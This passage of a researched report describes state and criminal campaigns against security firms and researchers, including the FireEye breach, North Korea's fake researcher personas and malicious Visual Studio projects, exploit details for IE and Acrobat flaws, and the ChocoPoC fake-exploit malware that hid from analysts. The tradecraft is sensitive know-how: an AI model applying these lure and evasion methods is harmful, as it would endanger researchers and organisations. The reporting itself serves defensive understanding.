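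The most damaging release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, a zero-click exploit that could take over a Windows computer across a network. Two attacks used it to spread between computers. WannaCry, in May, encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya, in June, began with a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers at companies around the world. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Schneier on Security's *FireEye Hacked* quotes a New York Times passage that put the cost of attacks using the NSA's tools at more than $10 billion.

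EternalBlue was a zero-day when the thieves took it, but Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit and two months before WannaCry. Much of the damage therefore happened on computers whose owners had not yet installed the available patch. NotPetya could also spread to patched computers, using passwords it stole from the machines it infected.

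The absence of zero-days in FireEye's collection did not by itself make the theft harmless, since WannaCry relied on a flaw that already had a patch. Judging by Qualys's figures, many machines were vulnerable. The more important difference is that the Shadow Brokers gave criminals and other states a powerful exploit they had lacked, while FireEye's tools used methods that red teams around the world already knew. FireEye's thief also did not publish the stolen tools, as the Shadow Brokers had done with theirs.

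### Russia's SVR and the other security firms

FireEye at first blamed only "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities". Its investigators had compared the intrusion with 17 years of their case records and found no match. They also asked Microsoft and the American intelligence agencies about the attackers' internet addresses, which nobody had seen used before. Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the behaviour did not look much like Chinese, North Korean or Iranian espionage and was most consistent with Russia's. This evidence is fairly weak because it is mainly a resemblance in style and the elimination of other suspects.

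The other witnesses differed in how firmly they blamed Russia. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had seen substantial evidence pointing to Russia's foreign intelligence service and none pointing anywhere else. George Kurtz, head of the security firm CrowdStrike, said his company could not corroborate Russian responsibility but had no reason to doubt it. SolarWinds had hired CrowdStrike to investigate its breach, so Kurtz's caution carries some weight.

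On 15 April 2021 the White House formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said American intelligence agencies had high confidence in that judgement. Russia denied involvement. The US government did not publish the intelligence behind its conclusion, but the attribution has held up well. In May 2022 the former FireEye team merged its file on these intruders with its file on APT29, a hacking group that Western governments link to the SVR.

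Mandia also received an anonymous postcard that reportedly questioned FireEye's ability to identify the attacker. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* reports that he could not tell whether a Russian agency had sent it.

The same campaign reached at least four other companies that sell security products, not always through Orion.

- Microsoft found that the intruders had read source code for how its programs authenticate users, according to Lincoln Daily News' *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike defend actions in major hack* (2021), a republished Reuters story.
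- Mimecast, which filters email, said that the intruders had obtained a certificate that some customers used to connect its products to their Microsoft accounts. They used it to go after a handful of those customers.
- Malwarebytes, an antivirus firm, did not use Orion. The intruders abused an application with access to its Microsoft email system and read some internal messages.
- CrowdStrike said that someone had used a Microsoft reseller's account to try to read its email. The attempt failed because CrowdStrike did not use Microsoft's email service.

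### Whether the intruders came for the tools

In its first statement, made before it found Sunburst, FireEye said that the attackers had "tailored their world-class capabilities specifically to target and attack FireEye". By February, Mandia was saying that they had tailored their capabilities to his company "and their other victims". The attackers had chosen FireEye from a long list rather than building the operation around it.

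The tools were probably a by-product. FireEye said in December that the intruder "primarily sought information related to certain government customers", and its investigators saw the intruders search for specific keywords. Mandia's account also supports this, since he said the intruders first took login credentials, then went to email and documents, and only then collected the tools. Kurtz told the senators that intruders often do not know what they will find in a network and may come across interesting tools or emails that lead to another company.

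Mandia, however, said that the intruders had "targeted" the tools, and he described the theft of source code and other software as a usual third step in the campaign. The SVR's hackers may have had standing orders to collect software wherever they found it, and a security firm's attack tools would have been an obvious thing to take. The theft would then have been deliberate, but not necessarily the reason they broke into FireEye.

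How much the intruders learned about FireEye's government customers is less clear. FireEye said it had seen no evidence of theft from the main systems that stored customer information from its investigations and consulting work, or from those that stored data collected by its products. Those assurances did not cover email, which the intruders went to as soon as they had the passwords. A red-team report on a government department, if emailed as an attachment, would have shown the SVR where that department's defences were weak, which is probably more useful to a spy than the software used to find the weaknesses.

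## North Korea's fake vulnerability researchers, 2020–2021

On 25 January 2021, seven weeks after FireEye disclosed its break-in, Google exposed a campaign aimed at individuals. In *New campaign targeting security researchers*, Weidemann (2021), of Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks state hackers, reported that hackers backed by the North Korean government had spent months befriending people who look for software flaws, and had infected some of their computers. Microsoft had been following the same campaign and published its own report on 28 January.

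An independent researcher may keep a valuable exploit on a computer that no security team monitors. Researchers also swap code with people they have never met, often under pseudonyms, so a message from a stranger about a flaw is normal.

### Building a reputation

The hackers began on Twitter in mid-2020, according to Microsoft. To win their targets' trust, they ran several personas, which are invented identities with accounts and a history. CyberScoop's *Fake Twitter personas, bogus blog delivered North Korea-linked malware to researchers* lists "James Willy", "Billy Brown", "Zhang Guo" and a supposed research group called "BrownSec3 Labs" among them. The personas retweeted one another and other people's good security work, and linked to a research blog that the hackers ran. Together the accounts had about 2,000 followers, including many prominent researchers, and their posts usually got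 several hundred likes or retweets.

The blog analysed flaws that were already public, so the hackers could write competent articles without revealing any of their own secrets. Some real researchers wrote guest posts without knowing who ran the blog, and others in the field shared links to it. Anyone who looked into a persona would have found technical articles, mutual acquaintances and contributors with real careers.

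At least one of the exploits the hackers showed off was fake. On 14 January 2021 they posted a video that appeared to show them exploiting a flaw Microsoft had just patched in Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Commenters on YouTube noticed that the exploit did not work. The hackers then used a second persona to share the original post and insist that it was "not a fake video". The group had a real zero-day at about this time, but could not have shown it publicly without alerting the vendor.

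Once the accounts looked respectable, the hackers started writing to individual researchers on Twitter and LinkedIn, asking a security question or discussing exploit techniques. If a researcher responded, the hackers suggested moving to email or a chat service such as Discord, where they sometimes sent files in encrypted archives. Researchers discussing an unpublished flaw would normally want privacy and encryption, so the suggestion was reasonable. But moving to a private channel also meant that nobody else could see the conversation and warn the target, and email filters could not scan the encrypted files.

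Some people were suspicious, including Hossein Lotfi of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. CyberScoop reported that he found one approach "too shady to interact". The personas had also talked to at least one journalist, Raphael Satter of Reuters, who posted screenshots of his exchanges with "Zhang Guo".

### A project that ran hidden code

After some conversation, a persona would propose working on a flaw together and send a project for Visual Studio, Microsoft's program for writing software. A project contains human-readable source code and the settings for building it, which means turning it into a program that a computer can run. These projects did contain source code for exploiting a flaw.

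Visual Studio lets programmers list commands to run just before each build, usually for chores such as copying files. The hackers used this feature, called a pre-build event, to start their implant, which they had put in the project folder under the name of a database file that programmers are used to seeing there. Their command checked that the computer had 64-bit Windows 10 and then ran the implant.

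A researcher could read every line of the exploit and find nothing wrong, because the malicious parts were in the build settings, which few people read, and in a compiled program that looked like data. Researchers also had a good reason to build the project, since they needed to do so to test the exploit. Microsoft called this use of a pre-build event innovative.

### Infection from reading the blog

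Microsoft said that the group had not contacted some of its victims or sent them any files. On 14 October 2020 the hackers tweeted a link to an article on their blog about V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The article claimed to show how to turn a certain kind of crash into a way of running an attacker's code. Between 19 and 21 October, these victims followed the link in Chrome and soon afterwards had malware on their computers, which Microsoft recognised as the group's.

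Google had seen several such cases. The victims were running up-to-date Windows 10 and Chrome, but shortly after the visit a malicious service appeared on the computer and an implant in memory began contacting the hackers' server. Google did not know how this had happened and asked anyone with information to come forward. It noted that it pays rewards for reports of Chrome flaws, including those attackers are already exploiting.

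Microsoft thought the blog had probably contained an exploit chain for Chrome but could not prove it. It suspected that the chain used either zero-days or patch-gap flaws, which are flaws already fixed in Chrome's public source code but not yet in the version available to users. Microsoft believed that not every visitor was infected, even on those three days. The hackers may have been choosing their victims, which would have reduced the chance of somebody capturing the exploit.

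The missing flaw may have been one in V8 that Google patched in an emergency release on 4 February 2021, when attackers were already exploiting it. An outside researcher had reported it on 24 January, the day before Google exposed the campaign. SecurityWeek's *Google Chrome, Microsoft IE Zero-Days in Crosshairs* pointed out the timing. Its source said the two matters were "unrelated" but stressed that the investigation was unfinished.

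Google's later statements sound more certain. Its *Update on campaign targeting security researchers* (March 2021) said that a browser exploit had been set up to attack visitors to the blog, and its *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) said that the hackers of 2021 had "used 0-day exploits". Neither statement identifies a Chrome flaw, and the group's Internet Explorer zero-day could account for the 2023 wording. The Record's *Google*, a news story from March 2021, stated as fact that the group had a Chrome zero-day, which went further than Google or Microsoft had. A Chrome exploit is still by far the best explanation for the October infections, because it is hard to see how else an article could have infected an up-to-date computer, but it is not known whether that exploit was a zero-day.

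### How researchers caught the Internet Explorer zero-day

The hackers sent some researchers a page from their blog, saved as a single file, and told them to open it in Internet Explorer. Code in the page fetched more code from a server the hackers controlled. The server was offline when Microsoft investigated, so the company could not tell what the rest of the attack did.

The South Korean security firm ENKI discovered the attack because the hackers had sent the file to its researchers. According to Duo's *Microsoft Investigating Reported IE Zero Day*, the file came with a request for help in adapting a Chrome exploit to Apple's macOS. Part of the article was readable in Chrome, but the reader had to allow the page's code to run and press a button to see all of it. ENKI presumed this was meant to steer people to Internet Explorer. If the reader allowed the code to run, the page downloaded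 more code in two stages, the second containing an exploit for a flaw unknown to Microsoft.

Stone, of Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, obtained the exploit and explained the flaw. Browsers keep the properties of each web page element, called attributes, in a list. When a page's code called for an attribute to be removed, Internet Explorer found its position in the list, ran some of the page's own code, and then used the position without checking that it was still valid. The exploit emptied the list while that code ran, which made the browser release the same memory twice. The exploit then got two different kinds of object placed in that memory. By treating one as the other, it could eventually read and change anything in the browser's memory.

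ENKI published its findings on 4 February but withheld the exploit because no patch existed. Sae-han Park, one of its researchers, told The Stack that the firm had sent Microsoft a demonstration of the flaw through a reporting page and by email but received no response. Microsoft replied that the report had come through an "incorrect channel". Microsoft's February updates did not include a fix, SecurityWeek (2021) reported, and the Slovenian firm ACROS Security released an unofficial one in the meantime.

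Microsoft patched the flaw on 9 March, nearly five weeks after ENKI made its existence public. The delay was risky because the attack did not require the saved file. Threatpost's *Exploit Details Emerge for Unpatched Microsoft Bug* reported on an analysis showing that an attacker could trigger the flaw just by getting someone to visit a website.

The hackers lost this zero-day because they sent it to people who analyze suspicious files for a living. An ordinary office worker would have been less likely to keep the file and work out what it did.

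### What the malware did

Microsoft gave the name Comebacker to the implant in the Visual Studio projects. It unpacked a second file and set it to start whenever the user logged in. On some computers the hackers also installed a program called Klackring, which registered itself as a Windows service, a type of program that runs in the background.

An infected computer contacted its command-and-control server every 60 seconds, which let the hackers see the files and programs on the machine and copy information from it. Microsoft also saw them enter commands by hand to list every file on the disk, take screenshots and install more tools. They also had a tool for stealing passwords saved in Chrome. ENKI found that the Internet Explorer exploit likewise sent back screenshots and a list of running programs before fetching more code.

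The hackers' work was uneven. On one computer, they installed an old driver from the antivirus product Vir.IT eXplorer so they could exploit a flaw dating from 2017 and get into the kernel. Their exploit tried to overwrite part of the driver's own code and crashed the machine. The kernel exploit in Duqu 2.0 was far more reliable.

Microsoft discovered the campaign when Defender for Endpoint, its security product for organisations, detected Comebacker trying to gain higher privileges. The hackers regularly changed the names and locations of their files, which would have made a list of known names unreliable, but they could not as easily change what the implant had to do. Defender also raised alerts when Visual Studio started a hidden command that ran a database file, which it does not normally do. Microsoft warned that a busy security team could easily dismiss such alerts as minor. A researcher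 working alone might not have had a product that raised them.

Microsoft then found accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, whose names matched the Twitter personas. Twitter and GitHub suspended the accounts.

### Who did it and what they wanted

Microsoft attributed the campaign with high confidence to a North Korean state group that it called ZINC and now calls Diamond Sleet. It based this on the attackers' methods, servers, malware and accounts. Google also blamed a North Korean government-backed group but did not explain why. Kaspersky linked the attacks to part of Lazarus, a common name for North Korea's state hackers. The three companies, each with its own collection of malware, reached much the same conclusion, and I know of no serious rival explanation.

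The evidence on motive is less direct. Microsoft judged that security research was the likely objective. The April 2021 notice from CISA, which named exploits and zero-days, summarised Google's and Microsoft's reports and contained no new evidence, so it is not independent confirmation. The group's choice of targets is stronger evidence. Microsoft saw it pursue penetration testers (people paid to break into their clients' systems), private researchers who develop attacks, and staff at security and technology companies. The bait was nearly always a flaw or an exploit, which would appeal most to people who had some of their own.

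The Record mentioned another theory, that the hackers wanted access to security firms' networks, where they could learn about customers and their weaknesses. The hackers could have had both aims, since one infected laptop might hold an unreleased finding and the password to an employer's network.

Nobody has published a count of the victims. Google reported "several cases" of infection through the blog, and Microsoft referred to "some researchers". Condon and Rudis said that their company, Rapid7, knew of "many" targets, but targets who ignored the message were unharmed. Duo described the campaign as relatively contained. People who found that they had opened a malicious file also had little reason to say so publicly, because they worked in security.

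It is also unclear what the hackers got. Google and Microsoft did not name a stolen exploit or connect a later attack with one. Such a connection would be hard to make because a stolen flaw looks the same in use as one the attacker found independently. The origin of the Internet Explorer zero-day is unknown too. The hackers could have found it, bought it or taken it from an earlier victim.

### SecuriElite

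The group resumed its campaign soon after the exposure. On 17 March 2021 it set up a website for a fake company called SecuriElite, which claimed to be in Turkey and to offer penetration tests, software assessments and exploits. The company's supposed chief executive and researchers had profiles on LinkedIn and Twitter. Two other LinkedIn personas posed as recruiters, one for the antivirus firm Malwarebytes and one for "Trend Macro", apparently a mistake for Trend Micro.

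A company that trades in exploits has an obvious reason to ask researchers about theirs, and one of SecuriElite's email addresses began with "submit". The site also linked to an encryption key, as the earlier blog had. Researchers publish such keys so that others can send them messages that nobody else can read. Targets of the first campaign had told Google that the key drew them to the blog. Someone who is about to send a stranger a secret finding will want the key first, so it makes good bait for the people the hackers were looking for.

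Google had not seen the new site deliver anything malicious when it exposed the company on 31 March. It added the site to the list of dangerous pages that browsers warn about and reported the profiles. The Record wrote that Google had recognised the group by its reused encryption key, which would have been careless of the group. Google's own post says only that both sites linked to a key, not that the key was the same.

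### P4x and North Korea's internet

Alejandro Caceres, who ran a small American security firm called Hyperion Gray, was one of the researchers whom "James Willy" approached. Caceres said in Strike Graph's podcast interview *Hacking a nation* (2024) that a friend introduced the two on Telegram. Willy wanted to pay him to analyze a zero-day that Willy said was part of a full exploit chain for Chrome. Caceres thought the chain could be worth $4 million. The name "James Willy" sounded fake to him, but he was used to fake-sounding names from people who might be planning to sell an exploit.

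He opened the Visual Studio project in a clean virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from his real work, and clicked through a warning that a project's settings can run code. A few days later he recognised the persona in Google's report. The hackers had got nothing of value, but he was angry that he had fallen for what he called a basic phishing attack. The Stack reported in January 2021 that he was offering $20,000 to anyone who could identify the culprit, so this part of his story does not depend on what he said years later.

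A year later, Caceres, who has since given up his anonymity, told the magazine WIRED under the name P4x that he had repeatedly taken down North Korea's internet in revenge. He said the FBI had been no help. In Phaup's (2022) summary of his account, he reported the attack and the bureau ignored him. In the 2024 interview, he recalled three conversations with an agent, after which it was clear that nothing would happen. He had little to give the agent because he had already deleted the virtual machine and the malware with it.

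He used denial-of-service attacks, which overload computers until they stop responding. He rented servers in and around the region, including some in China, and traced the path data took from each into North Korea. Every path went through the same two medium-sized routers. He flooded those routers with traffic while attacking the web servers behind them, some of which ran old software with known flaws. He says the operation lasted about nine days and that the country was completely cut off for about a week of that time.

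Measurements from January 2022 support part of Caceres's account. Junade Ali, a researcher who monitored North Korean servers, described connections slowing down, then servers failing, then the main routers disappearing from the internet. But the outage on 26 January lasted about six hours, according to *N.Korean internet downed by suspected cyber attacks* (Smith, 2022), and email servers were reachable again hours later.

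Team Cymru's *Insights into North Korean ‘Internet Outages’*, an analysis of traffic data, found three separate attacks that month. The first hit the state news agency on 14 January for almost exactly three hours, as if someone had paid an attack service for that amount of time. The second flooded government websites for about 28 hours on 25 and 26 January, and the third hit the country's name servers for less than an hour on 29 January. Team Cymru did not say who was responsible and could not rule out copycats. Caceres probably caused the best-known outage, but the data do not show a total outage lasting a week, and others may have carried out some of the attacks.

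### The arguments over hacking back

Caceres told WIRED that if North Korea did not "see we have teeth, it's just going to keep coming". Governments had left North Korea's victims to look after themselves, and he had shown that one person with rented servers could respond. He says he later described the operation to American military and intelligence officials and urged them to set up small teams that could quickly run similar operations. By his account, they all agreed but then did nothing. He compares an attack like his to sanctions, as a way to pressure a government without going to war.

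Caceres's complaint about law enforcement has some merit. Stener writes in *Delegating Hacking Back* that the American agencies victims must rely on are short of resources and overburdened. Caceres's choice of target also limited the harm to ordinary people, since only a tiny fraction of North Koreans can use the global internet.

Retaliation of this kind is still illegal in the United States. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) explains that the main American anti-hacking law forbids denial-of-service attacks, even in response to an attack. Congress has twice declined to create an exception for victims. According to Stener, it was worried about attribution, foreign policy and immunity for the people hacking back.

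The North Korean case partly supports those worries. Several of the campaign's command-and-control servers were on ordinary websites that the hackers had broken into, so a victim who struck back at those servers would have hit another victim. Caceres avoided that by attacking the country's own connections, but he admits he does not know whether North Korea controlled the two routers. The January 14 attack, whoever carried it out, bounced traffic off other people's computers, many of them in the United States.

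Aspen Digital warns that retaliation can also start a cycle in which each side believes it is defending itself. That danger is greater when the target cannot tell who is attacking. The outages in January 2022 followed North Korean missile tests, and some experts wondered whether a foreign government was responsible. One angry man had caused them from his home. If North Korea's leaders had concluded that a foreign government was responsible, they might have retaliated against the United States.

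The American government has since become more interested in private help. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, it promises incentives for companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks", although the national cyber director says the government is not asking them to carry out attacks. Raghavan and colleagues recommend going to court instead. Microsoft did this in 2020 and obtained an order allowing it to disable servers belonging to the criminal network Trickbot. A court order can take away hackers' servers and domain names, but it would not have given Caceres the satisfaction of punishing North Korea for what it had done to him.

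His own method probably did not deter anyone. In 2023 Google reported that hackers, probably the same ones, were again befriending researchers online and had at least one new zero-day.

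## Fake collaborators, recruiters and job applicants since 2021

The North Korean hackers returned in 2023. Google found that they had talked to one researcher for months, first on X (formerly Twitter) and then on an encrypted messaging app. After winning the researcher's trust, they sent a file containing a zero-day exploit.

Google warned researchers before a patch was ready, so it did not name the software. The patch came out on 12 September 2023. In *CVE-2023-26369*, Google's analysis of the flaw, Lecigne (2023) identified the software as the PDF program Adobe Acrobat Reader, on Windows and macOS.

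A PDF can carry its own fonts, and a font can store its characters as small pictures. When Acrobat combined several of these pictures into one, it reserved memory for the result and then copied each picture to the position given in the font, without checking that the position was inside the reserved memory. The hackers' font gave a position outside it, which let them change one byte in the recorded length of a neighbouring block of data, so that Acrobat treated the block as longer than it was. A script in the PDF could then alter memory it should not have been able to reach, and eventually run the hackers' code.

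The flaw closely resembled the Windows font flaw that the Duqu group had exploited in 2011. Adobe's and Microsoft's font software share some functions, and Lecigne thought the hackers might have found the new flaw by comparing the two and looking for missing checks.

Once running, the exploit checked whether it was in a virtual machine and sent the results to the hackers' server with a screenshot. Researchers often open suspicious files in virtual machines, as Caceres had done with his Visual Studio project. The checks would have helped the hackers withhold the rest of their exploit chain from anyone who seemed to be studying it. Google never recovered the later parts, including the exploit for escaping the sandbox, which limits what Acrobat can do to the rest of the computer. The group had reason to be more careful, because it had lost its Internet Explorer zero-day in 2021 by sending it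 to ENKI.

### Research tools with something added

The hackers had also written GetSymbol, a useful program that downloaded debugging symbols from servers run by Microsoft, Google, Mozilla and Citrix. These symbols are labels that help a researcher understand what the parts of a finished program do. GetSymbol could also download and run any code from a website the hackers controlled. They published its source code on GitHub on 30 September 2022 and updated it several times.

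GetSymbol worked, and its source code was available to read, but an extra download is easy to hide in a program designed to fetch files from the internet. Google advised people who had run it to make sure their computers were clean, which would probably mean reinstalling the operating system. Google called the tool a "potential" route of infection and did not report any victims.

An earlier trap used a tool that researchers already wanted, IDA Pro, which translates finished programs back into assembly language that people can read. In November 2021 the Slovak security firm ESET reported a pirated copy of version 7.5 with two malicious files added. One ran during installation and set IDA to load the other, which fetched more malware from the hackers' server. According to NK News' *Experts see North Korea connection in corrupted malware analysis tool*, ESET attributed the installer to the North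 Korean group Lazarus because of the server's domain and the altered program. The Hacker News (2021) notes that investigators had already linked the domain to the SecuriElite campaign. The shared domain is fairly good evidence, since a domain normally has one owner at a time.

A pirated copy would mainly attract people without an employer to pay for the licence. They would also be reluctant to complain to the manufacturer if the copy behaved oddly.

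Lazarus later put Comebacker, the malware from the 2021 Visual Studio projects, into packages on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. JPCERT/CC's *New Malicious PyPI Packages used by Lazarus* (2024) describes one, pycryptoenv, which kept the malware in a file named like a Python test script, much as the 2021 projects had disguised theirs as a database. Any programmer could have installed these packages, so the victims may not have been security researchers.

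### Recruiters who set a skills test

Posing as a recruiter takes less expertise than posing as a collaborator, who has to know enough about software flaws to hold a conversation with an expert. A fake recruiter can still ask the target to open files and spend hours on a task. The target may also prefer not to tell their current employer about the approach.

Mandiant's *Stealing the LIGHTSHOW (Part One)* (2023) describes UNC2970, a suspected North Korean espionage group. The group ran LinkedIn accounts modelled on real people, moved conversations to WhatsApp and sent a job description tailored to each target. The document was usually a Word file that downloaded malware. One victim instead received what looked like a skills test, which included an altered copy of TightVNC, a program for controlling another computer remotely.

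In 2022 Microsoft saw very similar attacks by ZINC, the group it had blamed for the fake research blog. Some of the altered programs installed their implant only if the target followed the instructions. In PuTTY, a program for logging in to servers, the target had to enter an address from an accompanying text file, and in TightVNC the target had to choose a particular server from a menu. A security product that simply ran the file would have detected nothing suspicious.

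Mandiant noted the overlap with Microsoft's findings. It also said North Korean groups appear to share code and whole malware tools, so the recruiters and the fake researchers were not necessarily the same people.

Mandiant suspected that UNC2970 had specifically targeted security researchers in an operation against an American technology company in June 2022, but did not explain why it thought so. Many of the group's other targets were media companies. In at least one case, the hackers kept talking to a victim after security software had detected their file, and asked for screenshots of the detection, which could have helped them work out what had triggered it.

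The group kept using this method. Galli, Ion and colleagues (2024), also of Mandiant, found it posing as a recruiter for energy and aerospace companies. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in the last quarter of 2025 the group prepared its approaches by using Gemini, Google's AI model, to look up major cybersecurity and defence companies, their technical jobs and what those jobs paid. Knowing the usual salaries can help a fake recruiter make offers that are tempting but believable.

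A patient person could have found all of this with a search engine. Google did not connect the research to an attack on a particular security firm, and said that no state group had yet gained a breakthrough ability from AI. But with AI, preparing a separate approach for each target takes less work, and hackers can avoid some of the mistakes that used to expose them, such as SecuriElite's "Trend Macro".

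Russia-linked hackers have used fake recruiters too. *Cyber Brief 26-09* (2026), from the EU institutions' cybersecurity team CERT-EU, summarises a Ukrainian warning that part of the Sandworm group had posed as recruiters and IT companies since at least May 2026. The hackers were trying to get system administrators to install an altered version of WireGuard, a program for private network connections. The same brief reports that Lazarus was sending fake job offers to defence organisations and using a Windows zero-day against them.

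### Applying for a job at SentinelOne

North Koreans also apply for jobs at security firms. The American firm SentinelOne, which sells software that detects attacks on computers, linked about 360 fake personas and more than 1,000 job applications to North Korea's remote-worker schemes. SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target*, published in spring 2025, adds that some of the applicants sought jobs on the team that builds systems for the firm's threat researchers.

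A successful applicant gets a company account and access to internal systems without breaking in. Most of these workers probably want the salary. According to SecurityWeek, the scheme earns money for the North Korean government and only sometimes yields valuable data. But a worker who applies for the salary gets the same access as one sent to spy. KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to recognise attacks, hired a North Korean in 2024 who then tried to plant malware on its systems.

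SentinelOne's investigators worked with recruiters to keep some of the fake applicants talking and learn how they operated. The recruiters had already been filtering out and reporting fake applicants, and they spotted more once they knew about the wider campaign. The company has not reported hiring any. Its figures are for attempts, and one person can run many personas, so they don't show how many North Koreans were involved.

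Security companies rarely talk about attacks on themselves unless they have to. Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, could not remember a company other than SentinelOne publicly describing the full range of these attacks in such detail. A report about fighting off attackers is good advertising for SentinelOne, which sells protection against them, but the company also published technical details that other firms could check against their own records.

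### The company that handled SentinelOne's laptops

SentinelOne's second report, *Follow the Smoke* by SentinelLABS, describes how hackers it links to China connected in October 2024 to some of the company's servers that have to be reachable from the internet. SentinelOne noticed quickly because it monitors traffic to those servers. It concluded with high confidence that the hackers had only mapped the servers and checked which were available, probably in preparation for a later attack.

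The other incident was potentially more serious. In early 2025 SentinelOne discovered that hackers had broken into an IT services and logistics company that managed hardware for SentinelOne's employees. Someone who controls such a company might be able to tamper with a laptop before an employee first uses it. SentinelOne checked its own hardware, software and infrastructure and found no sign that the hackers had got any further.

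The hackers may not have been targeting SentinelOne. The malware, ShadowPad, infected more than 70 organisations between July 2024 and March 2025, including manufacturers, banks and government bodies, so the connection to SentinelOne could easily have been chance. SentinelLABS said it was unclear whether the hackers wanted the logistics company for itself or as a way to reach its clients. Once inside, though, they could have noticed that the company was handling SentinelOne's laptops, much as the SVR discovered from its list of Orion customers that it could get into FireEye.

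SentinelOne had high confidence that Chinese groups were behind both incidents but could not say which. Several suspected Chinese groups use ShadowPad, whose source code is not public. The servers used in the October probing resembled those used that month against a South Asian government organisation in how the hackers ran them and named their domains. SentinelOne took this to mean that one group was responsible for both or that two groups had hired the same supplier, since Chinese hacking groups often share suppliers.

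### Iranian phishing of Israeli experts

In June 2025 the Israeli security firm Check Point reported that an Iranian group had been trying to get into the email accounts of prominent Israeli security experts, computer science professors and journalists. Check Point calls the group Educated Manticore (others call it APT42) and ties it to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) says that some of the hackers posed as assistants to technology executives or researchers, writing by email and WhatsApp. Impersonating an assistant makes sense because people don't expect assistants to answer technical questions or have published research.

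If the target replied, the hackers sent a link to a fake Gmail login page or a fake invitation to a video meeting. The Record's *Israeli cyber and computer science experts phished by Iran-linked APT42* reports that the hackers wanted two-factor codes as well as passwords. These codes normally expire quickly, but an attacker who receives one immediately can still use it on the real site. The method needs no exploit and installs no malware for antivirus software to find.

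The group had prepared for a large campaign, with enough domains that blocking a few would not have stopped it. CircleID's *A DNS Exploration of the Latest Educated Manticore Attack* counts 129 domains and 12 IP addresses in Check Point's findings.

It is less clear that the hackers wanted software flaws. They targeted journalists in the same campaign, during heightened conflict between Israel and Iran, which suggests they were generally interested in what well-connected Israelis were saying to one another. But a security expert's mailbox may well contain vulnerability reports, and hackers who got into it could have read those too.

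Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT42 has also used Gemini, giving the model a target's biography and asking for a persona or scenario that the target was likely to respond to. APT42 also used the model to translate and to understand unfamiliar phrases.

### ChocoPoC

On 25 June 2026 a GitHub user wrote to the French security firm YesWeHack suggesting two pieces of exploit code for a new flaw in an add-on for Joomla, a program for running websites. YesWeHack writes scanners that check whether clients are vulnerable to new flaws, and tries to finish them before criminals begin mass attacks. Other people's proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, saves it a lot of time. YesWeHack's staff read the code before running it and found that one of the two pieces needed an obscure package called frint.

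Python programs often use packages written by other people, and those packages may require others. Frint required a second package, skytext, which supposedly added colours to text. Skytext contained a compiled library instead of readable source code, and VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, found nothing wrong with it. YesWeHack's *Don't eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), written with the security firm Sekoia, explains what skytext did.

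1. The victim installed the packages that the exploit required. This downloaded skytext without the victim having to ask for it by name.
2. When the victim ran the exploit, it loaded the library in skytext. The library checked for debugging tools and for the file name of the fake exploit, and did nothing if that file was missing. An analyst who ran skytext by itself would therefore have seen a harmless package.
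3. If the checks succeeded, the library altered the victim's Python installation so that malicious code ran every time Python started.
4. That code downloaded the main implant, ChocoPoC, from an account on Mapbox, a legitimate mapping service. To a network monitor this looked like normal use of Mapbox.

ChocoPoC stole browser passwords and cookies, text files, databases and command history, and it could run any command its operator sent. Files stolen from a penetration tester could include a client's passwords and a list of the client's security weaknesses.

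YesWeHack and Sekoia found seven fake exploits published between November 2025 and June 2026, nearly all for flaws that were in the news. PyPI recorded about 2,400 downloads of the skytext package, but that is not a count of victims, because it may include downloads by automated systems and by people who never ran the exploit. Downloads also jumped on 5 May, when many people were looking for exploits for a serious Linux flaw, so there may have been an eighth fake exploit that nobody has found.

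One of the earlier fakes had already ended up in MDUT Extend, a Chinese tool for testing databases, as a researcher using the name Ch1ngg reported in March 2026. Testers who would not have run a stranger's exploit could have got the malware from a tool they trusted. YesWeHack might have spread the malware in the same way, because it had begun contributing to Nuclei, a popular collection of scanning templates. YesWeHack thinks the person who suggested the exploit probably did not know about the malware.

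Nobody appears to have publicly attributed ChocoPoC to a state. YesWeHack and Sekoia were highly confident that one actor was behind all seven fakes, because the malware reused the same unusual identifiers and checks. They call this actor "the cybercriminal". The code contains Spanish words, and two of the email addresses apparently belonged to students in Indonesia and Turkey, but the attacker had probably taken over other people's accounts. None of this is strong evidence of who the attacker was or whom they worked for.

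### Why criminal and state lures look alike

Criminals and states have few kinds of bait that will get a security researcher to run their code. New exploits, research tools and job offers all work, and every exposed campaign shows other hackers how to use them. In 2023 an unknown group invented a firm called High Sierra Cyber Security and a staff of researchers to promote fake zero-days for Signal, WhatsApp and other programs. Dark Reading's *Attackers Create Synthetic Security Researchers to Steal IP* quotes William Vu of the security firm VulnCheck, who thought the group was probably after researchers' real zero-days. His guess would fit either a criminal planning to sell them or a state planning to use them.

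Other criminals seem to have started using the same bait simply to reach new victims. ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025) describes malware whose operators previously hid it in cheats for games such as Roblox. They then switched to fake exploits, with descriptions probably written by AI.

Criminals also attack security firms. Ransomware gangs want access to SentinelOne's products to test their malware against them or switch off a victim's protection. Some buy this access on criminal forums, and others have offered employees of targeted companies more than $20,000 for help. One gang, Nitrogen, impersonates real businesses and buys licences from small resellers that do not check their customers carefully. In August 2026 another group, ShinyHunters, phoned employees of the security firm ReliaQuest and sent them to a fake login page.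 CERT-EU reports that one employee entered a password and approved the login. APT42 had tried much the same trick on the Israelis. The intruders at ReliaQuest briefly saw a dashboard but, according to the firm, no customer data.

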